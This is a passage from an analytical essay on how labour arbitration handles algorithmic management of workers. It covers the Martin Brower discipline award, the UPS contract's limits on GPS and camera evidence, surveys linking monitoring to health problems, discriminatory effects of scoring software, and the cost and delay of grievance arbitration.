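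Arbitrators' lists of relevant circumstances are open-ended, but a formula has to name them in advance. It has no entry for a worker who learned that morning that her father had died. According to Dunsford, Daugherty himself warned that nobody could devise a formula that would let a computer turn the facts into the correct answer. Today's language models can read an explanation like hers, but an employer that uses one would still have to explain to an arbitrator why the model chose a three-day suspension instead of a one-day suspension.

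### Thirty-one years at Martin Brower

The best test of a fixed disciplinary ladder is the April 2026 award at Martin Brower, which runs a distribution centre in Delta, British Columbia, solely for McDonald's Canada. Years earlier, the company had set engineered standards for picking and loading, with a monthly pass mark of 95%. According to Canadian HR Reporter, one warehouseman with more than 31 years' service had Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off blood to the fingers, and nearly always bid for work with dry goods, the warmest of the warehouse's three zones. He was also on a retirement transition plan, according to HR Law Canada.

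In May 2024 the company began to hold everyone to the standard consistently. The warehouseman met it in two of the next nine months. The company sent him six disciplinary letters, with warnings and then suspensions. It dismissed him on 10 February 2025, and the Teamsters grieved.

Arbitrator Cathy Knapp first had to decide what kind of failure this was. A culpable failure is one the worker could have avoided, and *Wm. Scott* applies to it. A non-culpable failure comes from inability, and British Columbia arbitrators judge it by the criteria in *Edith Cavell*, a 1982 award about a private hospital. To dismiss someone on that ground, the employer must show that it:

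- set a standard for the job and told the worker what it was;
- gave her instruction, supervision and a reasonable chance to meet it;
- established that she could not meet it, and made reasonable efforts to find her other work within her abilities;
- warned her that failing could cost her the job.

Inability needs a separate test because punishment cannot correct it. *Non-Culpable Discharge in the Unionized Workplace* (2001), a guide for union representatives by the Industrial, Wood and Allied Workers of Canada, explains the related law on workers who miss a lot of work because of illness. It quotes a 1969 award by Paul Weiler, who later chaired the board in *Wm. Scott*. Weiler thought it obviously unfair to punish people for something they could not control, but held that an employer must at some stage be able to end the employment.

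According to the Industrial, Wood and Allied Workers of Canada, most arbitrators require the employer to prove not only a poor attendance record but also that the worker is unlikely to attend regularly in future. In one exception, a man had been absent 45% of the time over four years, and his record alone persuaded the arbitrator. A disabled worker is also entitled to accommodation, meaning changes to her job that do not cause the employer undue hardship. An employer that relies on software to forecast future scores would face the same demand for proof, and a forecast based on months when she worked in the wrong zone would be little evidence of how she would do in the right one.

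Knapp found that the Martin Brower warehouseman could meet the standard, so his failures were culpable and the company was right to use progressive discipline. Because it had chosen discipline, the company could not later argue that he had been incapable. But she found the dismissal excessive under *Wm. Scott*, mainly because the company had kept escalating the discipline after he twice met the standard.

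The collective agreement allowed the company to skip or repeat disciplinary steps depending on the circumstances. Managers testified that they moved everyone through the steps in the same way for consistency, and they gave no weight to his two good months or his seniority. Knapp called this a "pro forma approach" and found it flawed. The company did not warn him in any of its six letters that he could lose his job for missing the standard. It offered training only after each disciplinary meeting, and it treated a sarcastic remark he made as a refusal, though he had never refused training.

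His medical condition also counted against the company, which knew that he avoided the cold zones because of it but never held the detailed discussion with the union that accommodation requires. But Knapp also called it unacceptable that he had turned down heated gloves and taken little part in solving the problem, and she cautioned that long service "is not a free pass".

The arbitrator replaced the dismissal with a two-day suspension and ordered the company to make up the worker's losses. By then he had been out of work for almost 15 months. The company also had to retrain him fully, including on a warehouse kiosk he had struggled to use, and give him three months to build up his speed before holding him strictly to the standard again.

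Managers applied this ladder, and the accounts of the award do not mention automated letters. The reasoning would still apply to a program that sends the next letter after every failed month, because Knapp objected that nobody had used the discretion in the agreement, and the same would be true if the company left the steps to a computer. A vendor who defended the program as consistent would have no stronger an argument than the managers had. *Wm. Scott* lists consistent policy as one of five considerations, and the employee's service and record as another.

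An employer could respond by writing software that repeats a disciplinary step after a good month, states the risk of dismissal in every letter and offers training at the first miss. Those changes would address several of Knapp's complaints, and the software would apply them more reliably than a busy manager would.

A score does not show why a worker missed the standard, which is what the employer most needs to consider. An idle worker and a worker with numb fingers can both score 88%, so a program that answers every low score with a warning treats every failure as culpable without any evidence about the cause. Someone has to ask why the worker missed the standard before the first warning letter is sent. If the answer points to a medical condition, the employer has to talk to the worker and the union about other work or equipment.

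Knapp's reasoning may soon matter at another Delta warehouse, Amazon's, where workers got a three-year first collective agreement in November 2026 (Phan Nay, 2026, *BC Amazon Workers Get Ground-Breaking First Collective Agreement*). British Columbia law requires every collective agreement to include just-cause protection, so an arbitrator can now review dismissals there on the same principles.

An employer elsewhere might do better. In February 2026 the American arbitrator Perry Zirkel upheld a dismissal at International Paper, although the union argued that the progressive discipline policy was flawed and had never been negotiated. He held that the management rights clause allowed the company to design the policy as it did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

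A union can also lose arbitral review of a penalty by agreeing to it in advance. Dunsford describes two American cases from the 1980s in which the paper company S.D. Warren dismissed workers under a negotiated rule that listed drug possession among the causes for discharge. The arbitrators reduced the penalties to suspensions, and a federal appeals court overturned both awards. A union that agrees to a table of automatic penalties for automated flags takes a similar risk.

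### The limits in the UPS contract

American unions can also write rules of proof into their contracts. The Teamsters' *National Master Agreement* (2023) with the delivery company UPS, for example, bars the company from disciplining an employee based solely on GPS, telematics (data sent from the vehicle) or any later system that tracks employees' movements. The earlier wording protected only drivers, and only from discharge. For violations that warrant discharge, UPS must confirm what happened by direct observation or other corroborating evidence. If drivers are outside their delivery area, UPS also may not punish them more harshly because a tracker detected it.

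This clause addresses the false-alarm problem by contract, since a flag with a 31% chance of being right could not support a penalty on its own. Its weak point is the word "solely", as in the letter carriers' settlements with the Postal Service. The duty to corroborate makes the clause stronger for dismissals, but the contract does not specify whether a second sensor on the same truck counts as corroboration. It should count only if it would not make the same mistake as the first. A door sensor can support a GPS record of a long stop, but a second reading from the same faulty GPS unit adds no proof.

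The 2023 changes also left two sentences in apparent conflict. One now bars any discipline based solely on tracking. The other bars UPS from issuing a warning notice on that basis until it has held a verbal counselling session about an identical infraction, which implies that it may issue one afterwards. The two were consistent when the first covered only discharge. UPS could argue that the sentence on warnings controls because it is more specific. The union could reply that the negotiators replaced "discharged" with "disciplined" to cover lesser penalties, and that a warning notice is one.

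The largest exception is dishonesty, which the contract defines as an intentional act or omission meant to defraud the company. In such cases UPS may rely on tracking data alone. If a driver records a thirty-minute lunch and the GPS shows the truck parked for forty-five minutes, UPS can call the difference fraud instead of a long break.

*Technology & Discipline*, by Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group within the union, criticised this exception when an earlier version of the text protected workers only from discharge for a first offence. It reported that UPS had fired drivers over matters unrelated to stealing, and that the firings were "repeatedly upheld" under the fraud wording. The 2023 text adds that failing to recall accurately what the technology shows is not dishonesty by itself. A driver who wrongly guesses when she stopped for lunch three weeks ago is therefore better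 protected than the Zellstoff Celgar welder was when managers questioned him.

The contract also bans inward-facing cameras and any audio or video recording in the cab. UPS must disable the recording and monitoring functions of any driver-facing camera and, on request, give the union evidence that it has. The company may not use forward-facing cameras for discipline. Teamsters Local 396 told members that these terms had stopped the installation of driver-facing cameras.

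But the same clause permits driver-facing sensors, which may sound an alert in the cab when a driver seems distracted. UPS may use them to coach trainees and drivers in their first 30 days. It may not use them at any stage of discipline.

Some drivers think there is no real distinction between sensor and camera. The World Socialist Web Site's *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers*, a polemic against the union's leadership, reports that Wayne Adkins, a Teamster, took apart several of the devices for a grievance and found the same kind of image sensor facing the driver as facing the road. UPS had told one local that it had disabled inward recording, that the alerts went only to the driver, and that no data was available in the vendor's portal.

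UPS has the better reading of the contract on the alerts themselves. The device must analyse images of the driver to detect distraction, but the contract expressly allows driver-facing sensors to do that. UPS's position is weaker if managers learn about the alerts, and Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors* reports that managers in some areas have called experienced drivers into the office over them. If those managers got the alerts from the system, either UPS's assurance to the local was wrong or the settings have since changed. Even if a supervisor only heard the device beep during a ride-along, the contract forbids using that alert to discipline the driver.

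## Harms the tests catch and harms they miss

The UPS contract keeps a sensor's alerts out of discipline, but software can also harm workers whom nobody disciplines. A dispatch program might give a driver the heaviest route every day because her score is low, without any manager accusing her of anything. The argument that arbitrators will overlook such harms has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Arbitrators apply their tests when an employer makes a rule backed by discipline, imposes a penalty or intrudes on privacy.
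2. Some harms of algorithmic management involve no such rule, penalty or intrusion.
3. Arbitrators who apply the tests will therefore miss those harms.

Both premises have exceptions. Some collective agreements require the employer to act reasonably in everything it does, so a union can sometimes challenge conduct that involves neither a rule nor a penalty. Some harms that seem unrelated to discipline also involve it. The conclusion covers only the tests, and an arbitrator can also apply statutes on privacy, safety and human rights.

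| Harm | Under the tests alone | What else an arbitrator can use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | Caught | Privacy statutes | Awards on cameras |
| False accusation | Caught, if discipline follows | Rarely needed | Awards on just cause |
| Work pace and injury | Partly caught, if slow workers face discipline | Safety statutes | Awards on targets, argument on injury |
| Stress | Partly caught, as an effect of monitoring | Safety and human rights statutes | Conflicting awards on harassment, argument on software |
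| Loss of shifts, routes or pay | Partly caught | Seniority and scheduling clauses | Awards on both sides, none of them about software |
| Inferences from combined data | Partly caught | Privacy statutes | Argument, with one close analogy |
| Group discrimination | Missed | Human rights statutes | Awards on fitness tests, argument on software |
| Discouragement of union activity | Missed | Labour statutes and union-rights clauses | Argument, with one award on a union officer |

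Arbitrators deal best with constant surveillance and false accusations, because the awards on cameras and the rules of proof address them directly. A mistaken flag can still harm a worker if it only lowers a score or produces a memo that the worker cannot challenge, as in New York City's fleet.

### Grievances without discipline

A union can sometimes challenge a policy before the employer disciplines anyone under it. The municipality of Metropolitan Toronto ordered its ambulance crews to use warning lights and sirens on every emergency call, and the crews' union grieved although the municipality had disciplined nobody. A lower court held that an arbitration board could not judge the wisdom of a policy when no discipline was at issue. The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Toronto (City) v. Canadian Union of Public Employees et al* (1990) restored the board's decision to hear the case. Because workers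 must obey first and grieve later, crews should not have to defy an order to find out whether it is valid. The court also accepted the board's reading that the agreement required management to act reasonably, even in its discretionary decisions about equipment.

The municipality could have punished a driver who left the siren off, so that grievance still involved a rule. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Association of Justice Counsel v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2017) went further. Federal immigration lawyers in Quebec had volunteered for evening and weekend standby in return for paid leave. In 2010 their employer stopped paying for standby unless a lawyer had to work. Too few lawyers then volunteered, so the employer made the shifts compulsory. An adjudicator ordered it to end the compulsory shifts, and the Supreme Court upheld the order.

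The agreement required the employer to "act reasonably, fairly and in good faith". The majority thought it significant that standby affected the lawyers' lives outside work and that the employer had withdrawn a long-standing payment. Two judges disagreed, partly because they thought the adjudicator had made the employer prove a negative by noting the lack of evidence that it had no other way to cover emergencies. The majority replied that an employer need not prove there were no alternatives, but an adjudicator may consider realistic ones.

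A union could use this reasoning against a scheduling program that cancels shifts at two hours' notice, even if the program never penalizes anyone. The union would have to show how the cancellations affect workers' evenings, childcare and income, and the employer would have to explain why it needs to cancel so late.

The law is less clear when an agreement has no such clause. In a 1981 case about Toronto's police, the Ontario Court of Appeal held that a union must find its power to challenge a management decision in some provision of the agreement. Fisher and Sherwood (1984), in *Fairness and Managerial Rights in Canadian Arbitral Jurisprudence*, examined whether management rights carry a duty of fairness. Ontario courts later accepted an intermediate position. In the Ontario Divisional Court's *Air Canada v. Canadian Union of Public Employees, Air Canada Component* (2010), the airline had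 to use its management rights reasonably so that it did not defeat another term it had agreed to.

Lawyers for employers have noticed the trend. Hicks Morley, summarizing the standby case, states without qualification that employers must exercise management rights reasonably. Fasken (2017) discusses a Quebec railway that cut full-time hours from forty to thirty-five a week during a financial slump. The agreement said it contained all the limits on management's rights, and none of them covered hours. Fasken took the decision against the railway, which the Superior Court of Quebec upheld, as a sign that employers' residual rights were eroding.

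Defenders of arbitration therefore have a strong reply. A union can grieve a whole system, as Coach Canada's drivers did, and balancing interests allows an arbitrator to consider any relevant circumstance. An arbitrator can also find that a policy has become unreasonable over time. In the Purolator case, described in Law360 Canada's *Binding Arbitration* (2026), the arbitrator found a COVID-19 vaccination policy unreasonable only from June 2022, five months after it took effect. A reviewing judge upheld the award, and the company appealed again. An arbitrator could similarly approve a scoring system when it is introduced and rule against it after an update.

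### Statutes that arbitrators can apply

The reply is stronger still because arbitrators can look beyond the agreement. In *Parry Sound* (2003), an Ontario employer dismissed a probationary worker shortly after she returned from maternity leave, and the agreement barred her from grieving the dismissal. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the rights in human rights and other employment statutes form part of every collective agreement, so the arbitrator could hear her discrimination claim. Labour legislation in Ontario and British Columbia also expressly allows arbitrators to apply employment statutes even when they conflict with the agreement.

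A statute helps only if it creates a duty that fits the harm and the union can prove a breach. Proving a breach is fairly easy when an employer has failed to give a privacy notice, but much harder when the union claims that software has injured workers by making them work too fast.

### Work pace and injury

A union can use the KVP test to challenge a production target when workers face discipline for missing it. But an employer can speed up work without setting a target. If robots bring shelves to a picker more often, she has to work faster to keep up.

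George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study of Amazon by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran. They used data from more than 140 American warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, kept workers off the job. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems that often led to lighter duties. In online posts, some workers in the robotic warehouses reported pick rates two to three times as high, though they found the work less exhausting.

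The study concerns robots at one company, so it cannot isolate the effect of scoring software. How injuries are divided between the two categories may also depend partly on the employer's practice, since a company that offers injured workers light duty instead of time off will record fewer severe injuries. But the study's findings suggest that a safety record based on lost workdays can improve while a faster pace causes more strain.

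Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 was nearly twice that of other warehouse employers, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025). The Center, a union coalition, analysed the company's reports to the federal safety regulator. Its comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from software, robots, the kind of goods or the way Amazon reports injuries.

Faster work does not always mean more injuries. Mandel (2024), at the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, notes that US labour productivity has risen by about 140% since the early 1970s while the private-sector injury rate has fallen by 75%. He acknowledges that many dangerous manufacturing jobs moved abroad or were automated. The national figures also don't separate gains from better machines, which raise output without extra effort, from gains made by pressing workers to move faster. An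 arbitrator would need to know which had happened at the workplace in question.

### What two large surveys found

Two recent surveys asked workers about software and health. Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues surveyed 978 Swedish drivers and warehouse workers online in 2024 for *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* (2025). They scored each person's exposure to algorithmic management on 11 questions, covering topics such as automated task allocation and performance monitoring, and compared the 84 people with high exposure with those who had little or none. They adjusted for age, income, union membership and other differences.

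In *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2022 telephone survey of 27,242 workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland. Workers said whether their organization used digital devices to monitor them, allocate their tasks or shifts automatically, and have third parties rate their performance. The researchers estimated how much the odds of each health problem rose with each additional function.

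| Problem | Nilsson and colleagues: how common at high exposure | Müller and colleagues: odds for each added function |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, or stress, depression and anxiety | 2.12 times as common | 6% higher |
| Accidents | 1.92 times | 7% higher |
| Headaches (with eyestrain in the European survey) | 1.68 times | 11% higher |
| Muscle or joint pain | 1.54 times | 8% higher |
| Sleep problems, or fatigue | 1.30 times, possibly chance | 6% higher |

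The columns use different measures and cannot be compared directly, but the European effects are clearly smaller. A worker exposed to all three functions would have odds between 19% and 37% higher than a worker exposed to none. The European researchers also adjusted for time pressure and lack of autonomy. If software causes some of the time pressure, adjusting for it understates the harm.

Monitoring was the only function that Müller and colleagues linked to all five problems. Their result for accidents was weak. When they let the effect vary by country, it was statistically significant only in Greece and Sweden, so the high Swedish accident figure may not apply elsewhere.

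Neither survey can show that software caused the problems, because each measured exposure and health at the same time. Nilsson and colleagues recruited through Facebook and Instagram, which may have attracted workers who were already unhappy with their employer's software. People in distress may also notice monitoring more. The European sample was random, but it overrepresented people with higher education, and the survey had only a yes-or-no question about each function.

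Several American surveys had similar results, but they have the same weakness. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that workers under more intensive productivity monitoring reported more anxiety, more pressure to work at an unsafe speed and more injuries.

The best evidence on causes comes from a randomized trial that did not involve algorithms, reported in *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2025). A company removed a monitoring checklist from some of its stores, which brought benefits only where regional managers had predicted them. The benefits coincided with greater trust and commitment among employees and did not seem to come from the time saved. The company later kept a different checklist that helped coordinate production. The trial supports the view that some monitoring harms workers without helping the business, but it does not show how often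 monitoring by software does so.

### Using this evidence at a hearing

A union that relied on these surveys would have the same problem as the employer in *Irving*. An arbitrator would want evidence from the union's own workplace, and a single site may have too few injuries to provide it. Suppose a warehouse averages 10 strain injuries a year and records 15 in the year after it installs new software. Chance alone would produce 15 or more in about one year in twelve. A union would have a stronger case if it combined data from several years or sites and compared the injuries with the injured workers' pick rates.

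A union could also argue that a work pace that injures people breaches the duty under Ontario's safety statute that Hydro One cited to defend its background checks. The right to refuse dangerous work is less useful because a fast pace may damage a shoulder over months without making any one shift dangerous.

Stress is harder to bring under a statute. At Lafarge, Saunders set aside one driver's stress because he judged the intrusion objectively. Mondaq's *Arbitral Creativity* describes a more helpful award about an abusive supervisor at Toronto's transit commission. The arbitrator relied on the management rights clause and the safety statute, and implied a term against harassment in the agreement. But another Ontario arbitrator held that the same statute does not make employers answerable to employees for harassment, according to Mondaq (2017). Even if arbitrators followed the Toronto award,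 a union would have to argue that constant prompts from a program resemble abuse by a supervisor.

### Lost shifts, routes and pay

Helme's Oxford thesis on working time, *The 'Humanisation of Work' Principle* (2025), uses the term "temporal disciplining" for software that allocates time according to performance. Unions might bring such cases within the tests by arguing that this scheduling is a form of discipline. Suppose a program offers five eight-hour shifts a week to drivers who score above 80 and four to those below. After three weeks, a driver with a score of 78 has lost three days' pay, the same as in a three-day suspension. Her employer would need just cause for the suspension but may argue that it needs none for the schedule.

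Arbitrators consider the employer's purpose and the effect on the worker when they decide whether a measure is disciplinary. If the score counts late log-ins and managers tell drivers they can earn their shifts back by improving, the union has a good case that the employer is punishing them. Its case is weaker if the program is used only to send the fastest drivers where the company needs them most. The driver loses the same amount either way, so the premise about missing triggers is only partly true of this harm.

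If the loss is not discipline, the union has to rely on the agreement. A clause that assigns shifts by seniority would settle the matter, since the employer must follow it whether a supervisor or software assigns the shifts. Where the employer has discretion, some awards favour the union and others the employer. Canadian HR Reporter's *Collective agreement allowed discretion in releasing worker* describes an Ontario employer that was entitled to decide whether to release a worker for a temporary job but unreasonably refused. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Workers couldn’t influence schedule creation*, an Ontario city had to consider employees' preferences when it assigned work, but remained free to create the schedules. None of these disputes was about an algorithm, so the awards support a reasonable argument about dispatch programs but do not settle the question.

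### Conclusions drawn from combined data

A door log, a delivery route and a list of message times may each reveal little about a worker. But employers often combine monitoring technologies to analyse employees in more detail, as Molnar (2025) notes in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Management at Work*, a report for Ontario's privacy commissioner. Location records can identify the places a person visits, and workplace messaging software can record who talks to whom and when. An employer with all of these records could guess that a worker is pregnant, looking for another job or recovering from an addiction.

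Arbitrators can miss the harm from combining records because they usually judge one measure at a time. Even under Lamy's function-by-function review, an employer might justify door logs for evacuations, GPS for dispatch and message records for security, and each could pass without anyone asking what they reveal together. A union would need to grieve the combination, which it may not know about.

Privacy statutes provide a better basis. In the Crane Supply case, the Quebec regulator had already treated software-generated reports as personal information in their own right. By that reasoning, a prediction that a worker will resign is new information, and the employer has to justify producing it. This protection applies only where such a statute covers the workplace.

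The closest award on wrong inferences concerns a human assessor's error. In Mondaq's *Employer Held Responsible for Health Agent's Improper Diagnoses Resulting in Privacy Breaches*, a health agent wrongly diagnosed a worker with substance use disorders, and the employer relied on the diagnoses to impose two years of random drug and alcohol tests. The arbitrator held the employer responsible because employers are liable for the agents they hire, a principle Alberta's privacy statute supported. A union could argue that an employer is likewise liable when a vendor's software wrongly labels a worker as impaired. The employer would answer that it bought a product and did not hire an agent. That answer is weak if the vendor's own staff review the results, as Samsara's did at Coach Canada.

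### Discouragement of union activity

Message records can also show which workers talk to a union steward. An employer that disciplined them for it would lose under any test of just cause, and labour statutes prohibit interference with unions. But workers who know about the records may stop contacting the steward even if no manager looks at them. The union would then have no punishment to challenge and would find it hard to prove that the records had prevented conversations.

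Arbitrators can review some interference that falls short of discipline. After Canada Post barred a union officer from its facilities, the union relied on both the collective agreement and the federal labour statute, according to the Nova Scotia Courts. The arbitrator decided that the ban was a safety measure, not a penalty, but still examined it. That case involved a deliberate decision about a named officer. When software only discourages people from contacting their union, the union would do better to object to the data collection itself and ask what business need requires the employer to record who messages a steward.

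### Discrimination that no single case shows

A program can disadvantage a group without using data on age, sex or ethnicity. Atkinson and Collins (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and human rights at work*, explain that a combination such as postcode and educational history can stand in for ethnicity. They add that software setting the pace of work is unlikely to allow for disability, and that programs allocating shifts are unlikely to allow for caring duties or religion. Customer ratings can also carry customers' prejudices into a worker's score.

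Canadian human rights law covers unintended discrimination. A worker must show that she has a protected characteristic, that she suffered a disadvantage and that the characteristic was a factor in it. The employer must then justify its standard. *BCGEU v PSERC* (1999) concerned a female forest firefighter whom British Columbia dismissed after she failed a new running test four times, although she had done her job well. Her union presented evidence that most women have a lower aerobic capacity than most men and cannot reach the required level through training. About 65 to 70% of male applicants passed the fitness tests on their first attempts, compared with 35% of women. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the arbitrator's order to reinstate her because the government had not shown that the standard was necessary.

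That grievance succeeded partly because everyone knew what the standard was, and scientists had studied the difference between the groups. A worker whose software score has fallen usually doesn't know which factors lowered it or how the software affects other workers. Suppose a company has 100 workers aged 55 or over and 200 younger ones, and its program cuts the shifts of 12 older workers (12%) and 8 younger ones (4%). Chance alone would put 12 or more older workers among those 20 only about once in a hundred times. But one older worker's file would contain only her low score and a plausible reason for it. If her department has 10 older and 20 younger workers, and one of each loses shifts, the department's figures are almost no evidence of a difference.

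To see the pattern, the union needs records for all 300 workers. An arbitrator can order the employer to produce them, but they become relevant only once the union alleges discrimination, and the union may have no reason to suspect discrimination until it has seen them. The employer may also have no reliable records of ethnicity or disability. The union can ask members directly, but some will not want to answer.

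A union can use a policy grievance to challenge a rule without showing that it has harmed a particular worker. vLex's *Saskatchewan General Employees' Union v Saskatchewan (Environment)* (2018) summarizes a dispute about another firefighters' fitness test, which had a time limit of 17 minutes and 15 seconds. The test's designers treated a standard as non-discriminatory if a protected group passed at 80% or more of the majority's rate. The arbitrator found that none of the women or older men who testified had suffered discrimination, but that the test was discriminatory on its face because of its potential effect on those groups. He accepted that the job required a fitness test but objected that the 80% rule had made the passing score partly arbitrary.

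A lower-court judge quashed the award, and the union appealed. After the Court of Appeal ruled, the government tried to take the case further, but the Supreme Court of Canada (2019) refused to hear it.

The arbitrator had good reason to distrust the 80% rule. If 90% of men and 72% of women pass a test, the women's pass rate is exactly 80% of the men's, which meets the rule. But 28% of the women fail, compared with 10% of the men. Scoring software that a vendor advertises as fair because it meets this rule may still fail women nearly three times as often as men.

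### When an effect is ordinary management

Employers can accept that software has these effects and still deny that arbitrators should review them. They can argue that someone always gets the heavy route, that employers have always set the speed of the line, and that if every allocation had to be reasonable, a union could take any unpopular schedule to arbitration. They would add that unions can bargain for limits on pace and scheduling, and sometimes give up those limits for higher pay. An arbitrator who later imposes such a limit gives the union something it did not win in bargaining. Weiler noted that the usual arbitration clause requires arbitrators to interpret and apply the agreement.

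Some awards support this view. Mondaq describes one in which an arbitrator allowed the ice cream maker Good Humor-Breyers to reassign duties on a production line, partly to reduce "lost time", where the agreement did not address the issue. CCPartners' *They Do Exist! Unionized Employers Do Have Management Rights* (2017) responded to the standby case by reminding employers that they still have management rights but should use them carefully. In November 2025, a Lancaster House (2025) session for labour lawyers still treated as an open question whether those rights justify using AI to evaluate employees.

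The employer's argument is most convincing for decisions that both sides expected when they bargained, such as a dispatcher's choice of routes. It is less convincing for software that the employer installs a year into a three-year agreement, because the union had no chance to ask for a limit and, in Canada, cannot strike for one mid-contract. The argument is stronger in the United States, where the employer may have to bargain before installing the software. Silence in an agreement can also count against the employer. In the standby case, the parties had recently concluded an agreement with no standby clause, and the Supreme Court's majority treated this as one reason the employer could not impose standby on its own.

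## Whether case-by-case arbitration can keep up

Software can send a thousand warnings overnight at almost no cost. Even with a good legal argument, a union needs for each grievance a steward's time, an arbitrator's fee and a hearing date that suits both sides. Most of the discipline could therefore stand even if the employer lost every case that reached a hearing.

A warehouse with 1,000 workers that used a program to warn the slowest 5% each week would issue 2,600 warnings a year. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS), the US agency that supplies lists of arbitrators, appointed 2,621 arbitrators nationwide between October 2025 and mid-July 2026 (FMCS, 2026). One warehouse could therefore produce about as many disputes in a year as the agency handled in nine and a half months, though the national total is higher because many unions and employers choose arbitrators without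 the agency.

### How long a case takes

American cases that went through FMCS in the 2025 fiscal year took an average of 113 days from the grievance to the request for a list of arbitrators and another 320 days to the award (FMCS, *Time between Milestones*, 2025). Quebec's cases take more than twice as long, an average of 974 days, according to the province's labour advisory committee, the CCTM (2025), which first reported that figure in 2023.

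| Stage | United States (FMCS cases) | Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance to appointment of the arbitrator | 169 days | 381 days |
| Appointment to hearing | 155 days | 339 days |
| First to last hearing day | Not separate | 168 days |
| Hearing to award | 90 days | 81 days |
| Whole case | 434 days | 974 days |

The average times for each stage do not add up exactly to the totals, probably because each covers a slightly different set of cases. Arbitrators cause little of the delay in either place. In Quebec they take 81 of the 974 days to decide. In the United States, 53 of the 90 days after the hearing pass before the two sides file their final written arguments. Most of the total time is spent on the grievance procedure, choosing an arbitrator and finding hearing dates.

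The Stericycle case in Ontario was much slower. The company dismissed the worker on 24 March 2021, and the first hearing day came 433 days later, about as long as an entire average American case. The arbitrator, Jesin, heard the case on seven days spread over almost four years, with one gap of 14 months. He issued the award 41 days after the last hearing day, more than five years after the dismissal.

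The arbitrator upheld the dismissal, but if the worker had won, the company could have owed years of back pay. *How warehousing grievances boosts back pay risk for Canadian employers*, in *Canadian HR Reporter*, describes another case, in which the railway CN dismissed a mechanic after a profane outburst at a supervisor. His grievance sat for several years. The arbitrator in his case found that both sides had tolerated the delay, reinstated him and ordered substantial back pay.

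A union can also lose a grievance through delay. Mathews Dinsdale's *35 Years of Service, 16 Months of Silence* describes a 2026 award in which the arbitrator refused to hear a grievance because the union had missed the agreement's deadline for referring it to arbitration. Under a Quebec law scheduled to take effect on 28 October 2026, any union that files a grievance must have an arbitrator in place within six months or be presumed to have dropped the case, according to Langlois' *Recent legislative developments in Québec labour law*. The union can rebut the presumption or ask a tribunal for more time. The rule should shorten ordinary cases, but a union with hundreds of grievances over automated warnings would have to appoint arbitrators for all of them or ask for hundreds of extensions.

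An employer has less reason to hurry the arbitration of a warning than of a dismissal, because a warned worker loses no pay and so no back pay builds up.

### What a case costs

Arbitrators on the FMCS list charge an average of $1,889 a day, with individual rates from $750 to $5,000, according to FMCS's *Average Arbitrator Per Diem Rates* (2025). If an arbitrator bills one day for the hearing and two for reading and writing, the fee at the average rate is about $5,670, and the union's half is about $2,830. Lawyers and witnesses cost extra. Quebec's Ministère du Travail publishes each arbitrator's rate and average delay, so a union there can weigh price against speed.

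If the warehouse union took only one in ten of the 2,600 warnings to a hearing, its share of the fees would be about $737,000 a year, more than the $720,000 it would collect in dues from its 1,000 members at $60 a month each.

The union would probably arbitrate almost none of these letters, since few people would spend $2,830 to remove one from a file. But arbitrators generally accept earlier discipline that nobody grieved as part of a worker's record. By the time the worker has a case worth arbitrating, the unchallenged letters support the suspension and the dismissal.

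### Whether there are enough arbitrators

The FMCS annual performance report (2026) puts the agency's roster at about 1,000 arbitrators, so the 2,621 appointments average fewer than three each. The best-known arbitrators get far more work than that, and many arbitrators also take cases from elsewhere. Still, the United States does not seem to lack qualified people. The agency had sent out 8,078 lists by mid-July, a pace of about 10,000 a year, which is close to the number FMCS (2025) gave for the 2024 fiscal year.

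The agency narrowed its work in March 2025 and now mediates grievances only as a last resort and in exceptional circumstances. It reported 74 grievance mediations in the fiscal year to mid-July 2026, when it had about 100 employees, including 60 mediators. A federal judge had struck down a policy limiting its services and ordered it to reverse its staff cuts, according to the National Law Review. Mediation helps with a large caseload because a mediator can settle many similar warnings in a day without deciding each one.

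Some federal employees may not get an arbitrator. In August 2026 the federal mediation agency issued an interim rule that lets it decline to supply a list of arbitrators if it doubts it can lawfully do so. The change followed objections from federal agencies covered by President Trump's orders against collective bargaining, according to Government Executive's *Mediation agency changes how labor disputes move forward* (2026). An employer covered by those orders can in effect halt a grievance before an arbitrator hears it.

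Quebec has a shortage of arbitrators. The number on its official list fell from about 70 to 61, and roughly ten more had announced that they would leave in 2025. Five regions had none. When the province advertised for new arbitrators, 27 people applied and the committee recommended five. If many grievances about software were filed there, both arbitrators and money would run out.

### Millions of payments at the US Postal Service

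The Postal Service's grievance system shows the effects of high volume. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Grievance Management* (2026) reports 710,028 grievances in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. They led to almost 3.5 million payments worth more than $866 million, an average of about $250 per payment.

Most of the money went to disputes unrelated to software. Overtime disputes cost more than $252 million, often because supervisors gave extra hours to the wrong people. Disputes over employees doing work reserved for another union's members cost almost $80 million, and disputes over managers doing union members' work cost at least $40 million. The inspector general links the problems partly to staff shortages and inexperienced supervisors. At the sites it reviewed, 91% of managers had not completed the course on preventing grievances.

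The Postal Service and the union settled nearly all grievances themselves. There was about one district arbitration for every 240 grievances, and the 2,968 arbitrations led to more than $166 million in payments. Arbitration cost the Postal Service only $2.8 million a year in fees, travel and similar expenses, while the union stewards' time cost about $80 million a year, or roughly $340 per grievance. A system can therefore handle a very large number of grievances with few hearings, but only if someone pays for thousands of hours of discussion. The Postal Service pays for stewards' time, but many smaller employers do not.

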